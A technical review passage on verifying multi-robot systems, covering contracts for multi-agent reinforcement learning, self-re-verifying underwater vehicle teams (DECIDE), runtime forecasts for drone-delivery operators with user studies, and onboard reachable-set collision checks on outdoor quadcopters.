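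Drones usually depend on each other to meet their obligations, which makes the reasoning circular. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent an obligation and lets it assume that all the others meet theirs. The obligations are safety requirements, meaning that something bad never happens. For such requirements, the circular reasoning is valid if each drone's behaviour in a step relies only on what the others did in earlier steps. If all the drones start correctly, none can be the first to break its obligation, because the others have met theirs up to that point. The argument fails for a requirement such as "every drone eventually crosses the corridor", since two drones could each wait forever for the other to go first.

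*ScenicProver* (2025) is a framework that attaches probabilities to contracts for systems with learned parts. A run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. If the assumption fails in 30% of runs and the guarantee holds in 95% of the rest, the contract is satisfied in 96.5% of runs, but the drone may behave correctly in as few as 66.5%. The probability of the assumption therefore has to be reported along with that of the contract.

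In 2023, Parker described progress on assume-guarantee methods in probabilistic model checking as limited. Recent work has moved towards using contracts during training, as in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026), a paper on teams with different kinds of agents. Farooq and Iqbal have not yet tried contracts on their drones.

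### Other ways to verify learned policies

A tool can also build the Markov chain without copying the network, by querying it for its action in every state the model reaches. This removes the copying error but not state explosion. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) extends model checking of learned policies to several agents that take turns, with their surroundings modelled in PRISM. Farooq and Iqbal argue that existing tools of this kind cannot handle drones that each decide for themselves and exchange messages.

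Most mature tools check one decision at a time and don't model the robot's surroundings. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has an obstacle directly in front of it and laser readings that may be slightly off. The tool tries to prove that the network never chooses "forward" for any readings within the margin of error. Such a proof covers infinitely many sensor readings, which no simulation can do, but small errors that are harmless in one step can still add up to a crash.

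Reachability analysis starts with a region of possible states and computes where the network and the equations of motion could take the robot over several steps. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes this method and presents it as one of the more scalable approaches for learned policies. The computed region is always a little too large, and Marzari and colleagues note that the excess grows with the number of steps. The tool may therefore report a possible crash that could never happen.

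Farooq and Iqbal's networks also have a memory, a list of numbers that each drone carries from one step to the next, so the same sensor readings can lead to different actions. Their trees mostly ignore this memory. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, check such networks by drawing random memories for a given situation. A second program, trained on memories recorded during training, discards those that could not occur in that situation, and the tool counts how often the rest lead to a wrong action. On a 4 × 4 grid with one robot, the tool estimated a wrong-action rate of 1.42%, close to the 1.44% from an exact method. Without the second program, the estimate was 23.87%, because most of the random memories were impossible. Sampling took 0.03 seconds and the exact method took 223. On a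 16 × 16 grid, the exact method did not finish in 45 minutes.

Marzari and Marchesini also tested two robots that push a box together. On a 20 × 20 grid, the worse of the two robots chose the wrong action for 1.73% of its possible memories. At 99% confidence, the error in this estimate is at most 2.12 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 3.85%. By the union bound, the chance that at least one robot errs could be up to twice as high. These figures weight all possible memories equally, including those that rarely occur, so they are not the chance of an error per mission. Marzari and colleagues list teams among the open problems, including when it is enough to check each robot separately.

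Some researchers use barrier functions to keep swarms of any size safe. A barrier function gives each drone a number that is positive while it is safely away from its neighbours. If the controller limits how fast this number can fall, and the limit shrinks to zero as the number does, a swarm that starts safe stays safe. Each drone needs to consider only its neighbours, so the guarantee in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) holds for any number of drones. But that paper's barrier function is itself learned, and someone has to prove that it meets these conditions. Marzari and colleagues observe that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

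None of these methods shows whether a guarantee still holds when conditions change. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address this with a second probability. They build an interval model from data and compute the lowest probability of safe behaviour that it allows. They then use data from a new environment to estimate the probability that the model still fits. The result might be that the system is safe with probability at least 0.9 if the model fits, and that the model fits with probability 0.95. If the new environment is very different, the second probability drops, which warns the operator. The method could naturally be applied to Farooq and Iqbal's neighbour estimates, with clustered take-offs as the new environment. So far Peper and colleagues have tried it in simulation with a single vehicle, on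 a waypoint-following task and on a car that has to climb a hill.

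## Underwater vehicles that re-verify themselves during a mission

When a model no longer fits robots on land, an operator can often stop them and run a new check. Underwater vehicles are harder to reach because they communicate by sound, at about 0.5 to 5 kilobits per second. Calinescu, Gerasimou and Banks (2015), in *Self-Adaptive Software with Decentralised Control Loops*, presented DECIDE, which lets a team of these vehicles re-verify itself during a mission. They tested it in a simulator built on MOOS-IvP, software that also runs on real marine vehicles.

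This is a form of run-time quantitative verification, which ENTRUST performs for a single vehicle.

A check before launch cannot replace re-verification during the mission. Suppose the check shows that the team will take 1,000 measurements a minute, and one sensor then slows to a fifth of its normal rate. The result no longer holds for the vehicles, because the model assumes that the sensor works normally. Engineers could check every combination of working and broken sensors in advance, and three vehicles with three sensors each have 512. But 32 such vehicles have about 8 × 10²⁸, and a sensor can also slow down by any amount without breaking.

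### The vehicles and their requirements

Each vehicle travels at 1 to 5 metres per second and carries sensors that measure a property of the water, such as its salinity. A sensor takes r measurements per second and uses e joules for each. A measurement is accurate enough with probability p, which falls as the vehicle speeds up. With r = 4, p = 0.95 and e = 2, a sensor takes roughly 60 × 4 × 0.95 = 228 accurate measurements per minute and uses 60 × 4 × 2 = 480 joules. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain with seven states per sensor, and it includes the energy for switching sensors on and off.

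The team must take at least 1,000 accurate measurements a minute, and at least two vehicles must have a sensor switched on at all times. The team should do this using as little energy as possible. Each vehicle also has its own limits, for example using at most 1,000 joules a minute and no sensor with an accuracy below 0.9. Within those limits, the vehicle chooses the settings that best balance energy and speed.

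### What one vehicle can contribute

Each vehicle first uses PRISM to analyse its own model. In one example, a vehicle has two sensors whose rates vary around 2 and 4 measurements per second. For each combination of sensors, the software takes the range of rates that covers 95% of conditions, which for sensor 1 alone is 1.61 to 2.39 per second. It then computes the energy use at the highest rate, and the number of accurate measurements at the lowest rate and the vehicle's best speed for accuracy.

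| Sensors switched on | Accurate measurements per minute, at least | Energy per minute, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 J |
| Sensor 1 | 94 | 435 J |
| Sensor 2 | 193 | 535 J |
| Both | 279 | 984 J |

With both sensors on, the guarantee is 279 rather than 94 + 193 = 287. Both rates must stay within their ranges at the same time in 95% of conditions, which requires a wider range for each.

The vehicle sends this table, its capability summary, to all the other vehicles. The table contains everything they need to know, so they never have to model the sending vehicle's sensors.

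### Dividing the requirement

Every vehicle now picks one row from each vehicle's summary so that the team meets its requirements with the least energy. This is a version of the knapsack problem, for which fast algorithms exist. The vehicles use the same data and the same deterministic method, so they reach the same plan without a leader or a vote.

Gerasimou (2016), in *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems*, gives an example with three vehicles that have two sensors each:

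| Sensors on | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 185 (350 J) | 163 (392 J) | 213 (381 J) |
| Sensor 2 | 208 (292 J) | 190 (270 J) | 236 (321 J) |
| Both | 384 (647 J) | 343 (667 J) | 441 (707 J) |

There are 4³ = 64 combinations, including switching everything off, and only two reach 1,000 measurements. Using all six sensors gives 1,168 measurements for 2,021 joules. Switching off only vehicle 2's sensor 1 gives 384 + 190 + 441 = 1,015 for 1,624 joules, so the team chooses this plan.

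If sensor 1 on vehicle 1 fails, the vehicle can guarantee only 208 measurements, and it sends the others a new summary. Even with every working sensor on, the team can guarantee only 208 + 343 + 441 = 992 measurements, eight fewer than required. The selection problem then has no solution, although DECIDE assumes that it has one.

If the requirement were 950, the team would start with the same plan, and after the failure, vehicle 2 would switch on its other sensor. Its share would rise from 190 to 343, and the team would use 42 more joules per minute.

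The figure of 992 is cautious because it assumes that every sensor's measurement rate is near the bottom of its range at once. At normal rates, the five remaining sensors take about 1,290 measurements a minute. If at least 90% of these measurements are accurate, the team takes more than 1,160 accurate ones a minute, so it would usually exceed 1,000, though this isn't guaranteed.

The division also depends on every vehicle having the latest summaries. If vehicle 2 missed the message about the failure, it would keep its old share, and the team's guarantee would be only 208 + 190 + 441 = 839. DECIDE relies on existing communication software to deliver messages and detect lost vehicles.

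### Keeping to a share

Most of the time, a vehicle only has to meet its own share. Every 5 or 10 seconds, it checks its model with the current sensor rates and adjusts its speed and sensors if necessary. For example, the vehicle in the first table might have to take 193 measurements using at most 535 joules. When the rate of its second sensor is 3.68 per second, it uses that sensor alone and travels at 3.6 metres per second. If every vehicle meets its share, the team meets its requirements, because the shares add up to at least 1,000 measurements.

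A vehicle recalculates its summary if no setting meets both its share of the team's requirement and its own limits, if a failure rules out some of its settings, or if conditions are much better than the summary assumes, for example because a sensor has recovered. The team divides the requirement again whenever a new summary arrives or a vehicle joins or leaves. One disturbance can affect several vehicles, so they wait briefly for further summaries before they choose.

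Gerasimou describes a simulated mission of 5,000 seconds with three vehicles called Apollo, Hermes and Zeus, which had three sensors each. The table shows the guaranteed measurements per minute after each new division:

| Time | Event | Apollo | Hermes | Zeus | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Start | 384 | 190 | 441 | 1,015 |
| 1,000 s | One of Apollo's sensors drops to 20% of its normal rate | 189 | 396 | 447 | 1,032 |
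| 1,110 s | It recovers | 388 | 190 | 447 | 1,025 |
| 3,000 s | One of Zeus's sensors drops to 20% | 388 | 396 | 240 | 1,024 |
| 3,110 s | It recovers | 388 | 190 | 448 | 1,026 |
| 4,020 s | Another of Zeus's sensors is at 65% | 388 | 396 | 216 | 1,000 |

At 1,000 seconds, Apollo still had two healthy sensors, but its share also limited its energy use to 647 joules a minute, and running both together probably exceeded this limit. Moving the work to Hermes raised the team's limit by about 7%, from 1,624 to 1,734 joules.

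The vehicles handled smaller faults without any messages. When one of Apollo's sensors slowed to 55% at 300 seconds, Apollo replaced another active sensor with a faster one. At 2,000 seconds, one of Hermes's sensors slowed to 87%, and Hermes cut its speed from 4 to 2.5 metres per second to make its measurements more accurate.

### Computing time, messages and energy

In a three-vehicle mission, a vehicle needed 38 milliseconds on a laptop to compute its summary, less than 1 millisecond to select the shares and 26 milliseconds for each regular check. A summary was 71 bytes per recipient, which takes about a quarter of a second to send at 2.5 kilobits per second. In all the experiments, the team recovered within 0.8 seconds of the start of the check that found the problem. With a check every 5 seconds, the delay before recovery is therefore at most 5.8 seconds. When Apollo's share fell by 195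 measurements a minute, the team would have missed about 19 measurements during such a delay.

Calinescu and colleagues also compared DECIDE with an ideal team whose sensors never vary and which always uses the best combination of them. No real team could do as well. DECIDE used 18% to 21% more energy, partly because each vehicle plans for unfavourable conditions. The extra energy depends on the confidence level, which is the share of conditions that a summary has to cover. Gerasimou's thesis adds how often the vehicles could handle a fault without a new division:

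| Confidence level | Extra energy compared with the ideal team | Faults handled without a new division |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.3% | 52.4% |
| 95% | 18.3% | 80% |
| 99% | 20.6% | 83.8% |

Gerasimou considers 95% an acceptable compromise for three vehicles. A larger team would probably need a higher level. If conditions vary independently, the guaranteed probability that all the vehicles can meet their shares at a given moment is 0.95³ = 0.86 for three vehicles, but only 0.95³² = 0.19 for 32.

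### Local models and central control

In experiments with teams of up to 32 vehicles, the times to compute a summary and to run the regular check did not depend on team size, because each vehicle checks only its own model. Selecting the shares took less than 200 milliseconds even for 32 vehicles.

A central controller that checked a joint model of all the sensors took more than 4,200 seconds for two vehicles. Calinescu and colleagues estimated that it would take 983.5 days for three. With seven states per sensor and three sensors per vehicle, the model has up to 343 states for one vehicle, about 118,000 for two and about 40 million for three. The number of possible team settings multiplies in the same way, and the controller has to check the model for each one.

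The comparison shows the benefit of splitting the requirement more than that of removing the central controller. One vehicle's sensors do not affect another's, so a central computer could also use a separate model for each vehicle, collect the summaries and select the shares in the same 200 milliseconds. Gerasimou mentions this option but prefers to have every vehicle do the calculation, so that the team can continue if any one fails and no vehicle has to send the result to the others.

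The published message sizes are for three vehicles. In a team of 32, a vehicle would need about 7 seconds at 2.5 kilobits per second to send its summary to each of the other 31 separately. A single broadcast to all of them would be much faster. The summary has a row for every combination of sensors, so each additional sensor doubles its length.

### Requirements that cannot be split

Calinescu and colleagues list the forms of team requirement that DECIDE can divide:

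- Sums, such as measurements taken or energy used. If every vehicle delivers its part, the total is right.
- Products of probabilities, such as reliability, as long as the vehicles fail independently.
- Yes/no conditions, such as "at least two vehicles have a sensor switched on".

Collisions don't fit any of these forms, because a collision depends on where two vehicles are at the same moment. If two vehicles each spend half their time in the same narrow channel, they could be there together for anywhere from none to half of the time, and the overlap can't be determined from separate summaries of each vehicle. The vehicles in the case study travel close to each other, but their models do not include positions, so DECIDE's guarantee does not cover collisions.

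An engineer can sometimes replace such a requirement with local ones, which can be checked separately for each vehicle. For example, if each vehicle has its own range of depths and stays within it, the vehicles cannot collide, but none of them can use the water assigned to another. Vehicles that share space have to be checked together, at least in pairs.

DECIDE also suits only teams in which major changes are rare. If vehicles kept joining, leaving or breaking down, the team would spend its time re-dividing the requirement among its members.

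### When the calculation may finish too late

An obvious objection to verifying during a mission is that the situation may have changed again by the time the result is ready. Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks, in *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration*, accept that run-time verification is frequently too slow for real systems. They speed it up for a single underwater vehicle with techniques from other areas of software engineering:

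- Caching stores recent results. If a sensor's rate returns to a value that the software has already checked, it looks up the answer.
- Lookahead uses idle time between checks to verify situations close to the current one. With three sensors there can be up to 8.6 million such cases, so the software gets through as many as it can.
- Nearly optimal reconfiguration stops the search at the first setting that meets all the requirements and scores close to the best seen so far. If scores have ranged from 1.5 to 5.5, for example, it accepts anything from 5.1 upwards.

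Gerasimou's thesis reports tests on a simulated vehicle with three sensors, which ran 2,000 checks at intervals of 5 seconds. When the sensor rates varied by up to 2% in normal operation, all the methods needed only 5% to 8% of the usual verification work. When the rates varied by up to 10%, the size of the cache mattered. The table shows the remaining work as a percentage of the usual amount:

| Results the cache can hold | Caching | Caching with lookahead | Caching with nearly optimal settings |
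|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58.6% | 58.6% | 19–23% |
| 100,000 | 34.4% | 30.1% | 19–23% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.4% | 17.6% | 19–23% |

The lookahead figures exclude computation done in idle time. Lookahead reduces the computation needed when the vehicle has to make a decision, but increases the total. Accepting nearly optimal settings raised the vehicle's costs by an average of 28% with three sensors and 34% with six. These settings were less efficient but still guaranteed to meet the vehicle's requirements.

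These methods only partly answer the objection, because caching and lookahead work best when little changes. After an abrupt failure, the software often has to run the full check because it has neither seen nor prepared for the new situation. Accepting nearly optimal settings still helps, and so does keeping the model small, as DECIDE does. A vehicle also needs a safe default for when the check overruns, such as ENTRUST's two-second stopping rule. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for a requirement about measurements per minute, but it could be too long for avoiding an obstacle.

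### Later work on decentralised control

Underwater vehicles have remained a popular test case. Gerasimou, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) published *UNDERSEA*, a test case with PRISM built in, for other researchers to use. *Feature-Oriented Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2025) uses probabilistic model checking to examine how much environmental conditions affect an underwater vehicle.

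The most direct successor to DECIDE is nuDECIDE, which was developed for teams with different types of robot (Yonbawi, 2021, *Decentralised Control for Distributed Self-adaptive Systems with Strict Quality-of-Service Requirements*). It can divide the work in several ways. Linear programming suits work that can be split at any point, such as metres of pipeline, and integer programming suits whole tasks, such as emptying a bin. A Markov decision process can also account for the chance that a robot's actions will fail.

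Yonbawi tested the first of these with three small wheeled robots that simulated a search for gas leaks along a pipeline. Robot 1 could detect methane, robot 2 propane, and robot 3 both. When robot 3 failed, the others noticed after about 35 seconds because its regular "alive" messages had stopped. They divided the work again, but their shares did not change because both were already using almost all of the 15 minutes allowed per round. The inspected length therefore fell from 7.8 to 5.2 metres, and the rest was left to a human inspector. Dividing the work took less than a thousandth of a second even for 42 simulated robots.

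DECIDE's figure of 5.8 seconds assumes that the communication software reports a lost vehicle promptly, so it needs correcting for the delay in noticing the failure.

Other recent methods adapt during the mission without computing probabilities. In *A Field-Based Approach for Runtime Replanning in Swarm Robotics Missions* (Aguzzi, Baiardi and colleagues, 2025), robots continually tell their neighbours which robots are active and which tasks are finished. When the set of active robots changes, the team makes a new plan that gives each remaining task to a robot that can add it to its route with little extra travel. In simulations, the teams did almost as well as with an ideal central planner if their radios reached far enough. The method scales well, but it does not estimate the probability of mission success.

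AMAR, described in the dissertation *Adaptação com Garantias de Missão em Sistemas Multi-Robô*, prepares alternative plans for a robot team in advance and verifies that the team can carry out each one. During the mission, monitors detect when the team has to switch plans. The programme of SEAMS (2026), a conference on self-adaptive software, included a short paper by Vicente Romeiro and colleagues on assured mission adaptation for robot teams.

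The contracts in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* are closer to DECIDE's shares. Each contract covers one part of the team's task and sets a time limit and a required probability of success. An algorithm assigns the contracts to agents, trains the agents, measures how well they do, and then adjusts the assignments and required probabilities until the team is reliable enough. All of this happens in training, not during a mission. The method also assumes that an agent can always wait without getting in the others' way, as in its running example, a chess-themed maze where several pieces can stand on the same square.

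## Delivery drones and forecasts for their operator

The underwater vehicles act on their own verification results, but in *Successful Swarms* (Gu, Hunt and colleagues, 2023) the results go to a human operator. The operator watches a swarm of simulated drones carry parcels from a hub, while a panel beside the map gives the probability that they will deliver everything. The operator uses this probability to decide whether to add drones, remove some or do nothing.

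### A new model for every forecast

The drones fly in HARIS, a simulator that runs in a web browser and adds noise to their movement to imitate wind. At any moment, HARIS can list the parcels still waiting and each drone's position, battery level and current parcel. A program called Sim2PRISM writes this information into a PRISM model as the starting state, runs PRISM and sends the forecast back to the operator's screen. Each forecast uses a new model, so it accounts for any drone the operator has just added.

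The model is a continuous-time Markov chain that simplifies the mission. It divides the area around the hub into seven rings, and a drone moves from one ring to the next at a fixed rate. The battery has four levels (high, mid, low and critical) and drains whenever the drone is away from the hub. Each ring has a failure rate for crashes and other hazards. Free drones always take the nearest waiting parcel, so the model has no choices and needs no policy.

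For a single delivery, the query P=? [ F delivered ] gives the probability that the drone eventually delivers. Suppose a drone takes 20 seconds on average to cross a ring and fails about once in 2,000 seconds of flight. It gets through one ring with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0005) = 0.990, and through two rings to a customer in the third with probability 0.980, if its battery lasts. The model is small, with 71 to 113 states, so Gu and colleagues computed exact answers in advance for seven rings and three battery levels and stored the 21 numbers in a table. The software treats the drones as independent and multiplies their probabilities to get the chance that all current deliveries succeed, which is 0.905 for five drones like this one.

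The whole mission needs a joint model, because drones return, recharge and take further parcels. For five parcels in the nearest ring, its size grows as follows:

| Drones | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1,100 | 79,000 | 4.8 million | 270 million | 12 billion |

With one drone, each extra parcel adds only 120 states, so the model suits missions with few drones and many parcels. An exact check took almost three days for four drones and ran out of memory for five. The drones are identical, so merging states that differ only in which drone is where could shrink the five-drone model by a factor of up to 5! = 120. That would still leave about 100 million states.

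Gu and colleagues therefore estimate the answer by sampling runs of the model, which took at most a second for four drones. They repeated the estimate 100 times for each swarm size from one to four drones, and every estimate was within 2% of the exact answer. Estimates from 1,000 runs each would vary by about this much for a probability near 0.95.

The operator can also ask about possible actions before taking them. In one example, five drones have 35 parcels to deliver, and the model compares keeping all five, adding one and removing one, each with and without recharging. Another example shows how replacing some drones with faster ones changes the chance of delivering 70 parcels and the number of recharges.

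### From a probability to a completion time

Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, tested such forecasts on people. They thought participants might find a probability hard to interpret, so the screen shows an estimated completion time. PRISM estimates

P=? [ F≤T all delivered ]

for different values of T. The displayed time is the current time plus the T at which this probability reaches 0.99. If the model gives the drones an even chance of finishing within 70 seconds and a 99% chance of finishing within 110, then after four minutes the screen shows 5:50, although the most likely finish is closer to 5:10. A circle around the time turns from green to yellow to red as the forecast approaches and passes the deadline. The buttons for adding and removing a drone show how the completion time and the cost would change, so the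 software has to make three forecasts for every update.

Abioye and colleagues removed the failure rates to spare participants the stress of losing drones. Since drones can recharge, every mission in the model then succeeds eventually, and only the time is uncertain. Preliminary tests also showed that the drones' travel times did not follow an exponential distribution, so they split each move into four shorter exponential stages. This greatly affects a forecast based on the slowest 1% of runs. For a move that takes 10 seconds on average, the 99th percentile is 46 seconds with one stage and 25 seconds with four.

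The 0.99 is an estimate from samples. With 1,000 runs, the displayed time is when about ten runs are still unfinished, and a few unusually slow runs can shift it. *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) uses a stricter rule to choose the number of drones for an inspection. It accepts a fleet only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval from 1,000 simulated missions is at least 0.95, which requires a little over 960 successes. Under a similar rule, the displayed delivery time would be when only about three of 1,000 runs are unfinished.

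### Sixty people with and without the forecast

Abioye and colleagues recruited 60 people online. Each flew two simulated missions, one with the forecast and one without, and half of them had the forecast first. A mission consisted of 40 deliveries within six minutes on a budget of £2,000, with four to ten drones. More drones finished sooner but cost more per second. The table shows the averages:

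| | Without forecast | With forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed, out of 40 | 38.80 | 39.55 |
| Completion time | 329 s | 314 s |
| Drones in use | 5.79 | 6.10 |
| Cost per delivery | £52.85 | £52.83 |
| Workload score | 4.74 | 4.77 |

Only the differences in deliveries and time are statistically significant. Because nobody could make more than 40 deliveries, the small average gain of 0.75 doesn't show how many more participants met the deadline with the forecast. According to the longer 2025 article, 46 of the 60 participants delivered everything in time with the forecast and 29 without it. Those who missed the deadline were typically about two parcels short.

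If unfinished missions were counted as 360 seconds each, the 15-second gain came entirely from more missions finishing. On that assumption, the missions that finished were no faster, averaging about 300 seconds with the forecast and 296 without it.

The published test statistics match those for two separate groups of 60, so the analysis appears to ignore that each person flew both missions. The conclusion about the deadline holds even when this is taken into account. In the pairing of results least favourable to the forecast, 31 people succeeded only with it and 14 only without it, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time.

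One participant used the forecast to "hover around the 6-minute mark". If everyone had kept the displayed time at or below six minutes until the end, and the model was right, about one mission in 100 would have been late, but 14 of 60 were. Some participants probably accepted a late forecast to save money, or reacted too slowly, but the forecasts may also have been too optimistic. Neither article reports how often missions finished by the displayed time, which Abioye and colleagues could count from their logs to test the forecasts.

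Almost nobody met the budget. Three participants did so in time without the forecast, and four did with it. The published cost per second for n drones is 0.1n² + 1.3 pounds, which gives about £1,540 for six drones over 314 seconds. Participants spent about £2,090 on average, so the simulator probably used a different formula.

The participants were also mostly novices, and their drones never failed or lost contact with the hub. Both the drones and the model's parameters came from HARIS, so the forecasts matched the mission more closely than they would in the field.

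### A random forecast did almost as well

The 2024 experiment did not vary the forecast's accuracy. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, added two experiments with 60 new participants each, using a dummy forecast. It adds a random number between 200 and 400 seconds to the current time and ignores the drones completely. One experiment compared it with no forecast, the other with the verified forecast:

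| | Delivered all 40 in time | In time and within 10% of budget | Drones in use | Cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 25 of 60 | 19 | 5.57 | £51.46 |
| Random forecast | 46 of 60 | 25 | 6.45 | £54.40 |
| Random forecast | 49 of 60 | 26 | 6.68 | £55.47 |
| Verified forecast | 46 of 60 | 30 | 6.29 | £53.51 |

The random forecast helped people meet the deadline as much as the verified one did, but with the verified forecast, deliveries used fewer drones and cost about £2 less each. The cost difference is only just significant, and the gap between 30 and 26 missions near the budget could easily be chance.

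A placebo effect seems an unlikely explanation. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that people who believed AI was supporting their computer mouse expected to do better, but their measured performance did not change. The random forecast was also biased, which gave people something specific to react to. It predicted a finish after the deadline one time in five at the start of the mission, half the time after one minute, and always from 160 seconds onwards. Participants who believed the forecast added drones, which delivered the parcels on time and raised the cost. The number of drones rose sharply at about 300 seconds and then fell again, perhaps because people noticed that the forecast could not be right.

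The experiments show that a constant warning of lateness makes people finish on time at extra cost. They provide little evidence about forecasts that err towards "early", which are more dangerous because they can lead the operator to remove drones that the mission needs.

Participants with the forecast also saw prices on the buttons, unlike those without a forecast. Abioye and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference. The random forecast had the same buttons, with real prices.

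### Compared with an automatic stop

Automatic stops, like those of the inspection robot and ENTRUST, work quickly and need no human, but each has a single response, fixed in advance. A forecast can show that the mission is likely to be late several minutes ahead, while adding a drone still helps. It also shows the drawbacks of each option. Gu and colleagues make a similar point about monitors, which check what a system has done so far. A monitor can count 20 delivered parcels but can't predict the delivery of the other 20 because it has no model.

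An operator may also have knowledge that the software lacks. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* (2024), from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a light show with 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical glitch, as many as 440 drones tried to land in a river in an emergency, and almost 350 disappeared into the water. A human pilot would have known not to land in a river.

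The delivery experiments do not test this advantage, because the simulator already contained everything that mattered. A short program could have picked the smallest number of drones with a forecast under six minutes. Abioye and colleagues suggest that a future version could recommend when to remove drones, which comes close to such a program. Comparing the operators with the program would show how much the human contributes when the model contains all the relevant facts. A harder trial would include facts that only the operator knows, such as that a more urgent mission needs the same drones.

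### When the forecast is wrong

Starting each forecast from the current state reduces the error from a wrong model. Suppose a headwind makes every drone take 10% longer than the model assumes. After one minute the screen shows a finish time of 5:50, but the mission will actually finish at 6:19. After four minutes it shows 6:06, because the new model starts from the parcels that are actually left. An attentive operator can notice the forecast getting later, but by then a new drone has only about two minutes to help. The forecast also assumes that the number of drones stays the same, so it changes whenever the operator acts on it.

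This correction depends on knowing the current state. Abioye and colleagues assume perfect communication between the drones and the hub. If a drone loses contact, the model may start from a state in which that drone is still working, even though it has already crashed.

Gu and colleagues propose updating the model's rates from the real system during the mission, which would correct the cause of the headwind error. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, use a fast statistical test to compare an agent's observations with its model's predictions, and the agent reassesses its chances when the two disagree. They tested this on a simulated delivery task. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) instead builds a safety margin into the prediction, using an estimate of how far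 the current situation differs from the training data. It was tested on simulated drones flying between 14 obstacles at a reference speed of 5.9 instead of the 6 used in training, a change of less than 2% and much milder than the headwind in the example.

Abioye and colleagues also suggest showing the operator how confident the forecast is. A confidence score computed from the samples alone would not account for the headwind, since drawing more samples from a wrong model makes its forecast more precise but no more accurate. In the field, the score would have to reflect how well earlier forecasts matched what the drones did.

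## Collision checks carried out on board each drone

A person may take a minute to decide how to respond to a delivery forecast, but two drones flying towards each other at 10 metres per second each get 20 metres closer every second, so they have to check for collisions and respond on board. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested this outdoors with eight quadcopters in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. Of the 330 research papers on robot teams that they surveyed, only 8% included outdoor experiments and only 1% flew more than three drones outdoors.

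### The positions a drone could reach

Each drone carries a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer), a GPS receiver and a low-power radio. Every half second the drone computes its reachable set, which is meant to contain every position and velocity it could have during the next four seconds. The set is a box, with one interval for each coordinate. It starts as the GPS reading with a margin of 1.5 metres for position and 1.5 metres per second for velocity. The program then pushes each face of the box outwards far enough to contain any motion the model allows during a time step, and repeats this until it has covered four seconds.

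Long time steps are quick to compute but make the box too large. The program therefore first covers the four seconds in a single step, then keeps halving the step and starting again until it reaches its time limit of 5 milliseconds.

The drone broadcasts a box that bounds the result, along with the time of the calculation. Any drone that receives the message checks whether that box overlaps its own. If the boxes don't overlap, the pair is safe until the received box expires. If they do, the receiving drone brakes and hovers until the ground station clears it. Each drone only compares boxes with its neighbours, so none needs a joint model or a central computer.

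Suppose drone A is at 0 metres and flies right at 5 metres per second, while drone B is at 62 metres and flies left at the same speed. With the margins, A starts at 1.5 metres at most and flies at 6.5 metres per second at most, so within four seconds it gets no further than 1.5 + 4 × 6.5 = 27.5 metres.

| Time | A's set | B's set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −1.5 to 27.5 m | 34.5 to 63.5 m | no overlap |
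| 0.5 s | 1 to 30 m | 32 to 61 m | no overlap |
| 1 s | 3.5 to 32.5 m | 29.5 to 58.5 m | overlap, so both brake |

The drones would meet after 6.2 seconds, and the warning comes 5.2 seconds before that. This lead time is longer than the horizon because the margins make each drone look closer and faster than it is.

A delayed message shortens the guarantee but doesn't make it false. If B's first set takes half a second to arrive, it still describes B until the clock reaches four seconds, so A can rule out a collision for the remaining 3.5 seconds. A drone discards a set that arrives after it has expired. Phillips and colleagues synchronise the clocks by GPS and treat them as equal. They adapted their method from *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), which subtracts the possible error of both clocks from the time remaining. In one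 of that paper's simulated runs, a received set had 1.651 seconds left and each clock could be off by 3 milliseconds, so the quadcopter's guarantee lasted 1.645 seconds.

The sets do not cover sharp turns, because the model extends the drone's current motion in a straight line. At 5 metres per second the box reaches 7.5 metres to each side, but a drone that turns at a right angle can be 20 metres to the side after four seconds. The four-second guarantee therefore holds only while both drones roughly keep their course, and the system relies on the next check to catch a turn. A box that allowed for any turn at the top speed of 10 metres per second would need to extend more than 40 metres in every direction.

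### 140 forced collisions

In the flight tests, the drones followed a target over an area of 7,800 square metres, all at the same height. The ground station then ordered every drone to the same point. The software detected all 140 attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, and the drones stopped in time.

If the 140 attempts were independent, a perfect record would show with 95% confidence that the check misses at most about 2% of such cases. The evidence is somewhat weaker because several drones took part in each swarm flight and shared the same radio conditions.

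The earlier simulations had been far too optimistic about the radio:

| | Simulation, 2019 | Outdoors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 8 | 8 |
| Horizon | 2 s | 4 s |
| Time between checks | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Time to compute a set | 10 ms | about 5 ms |
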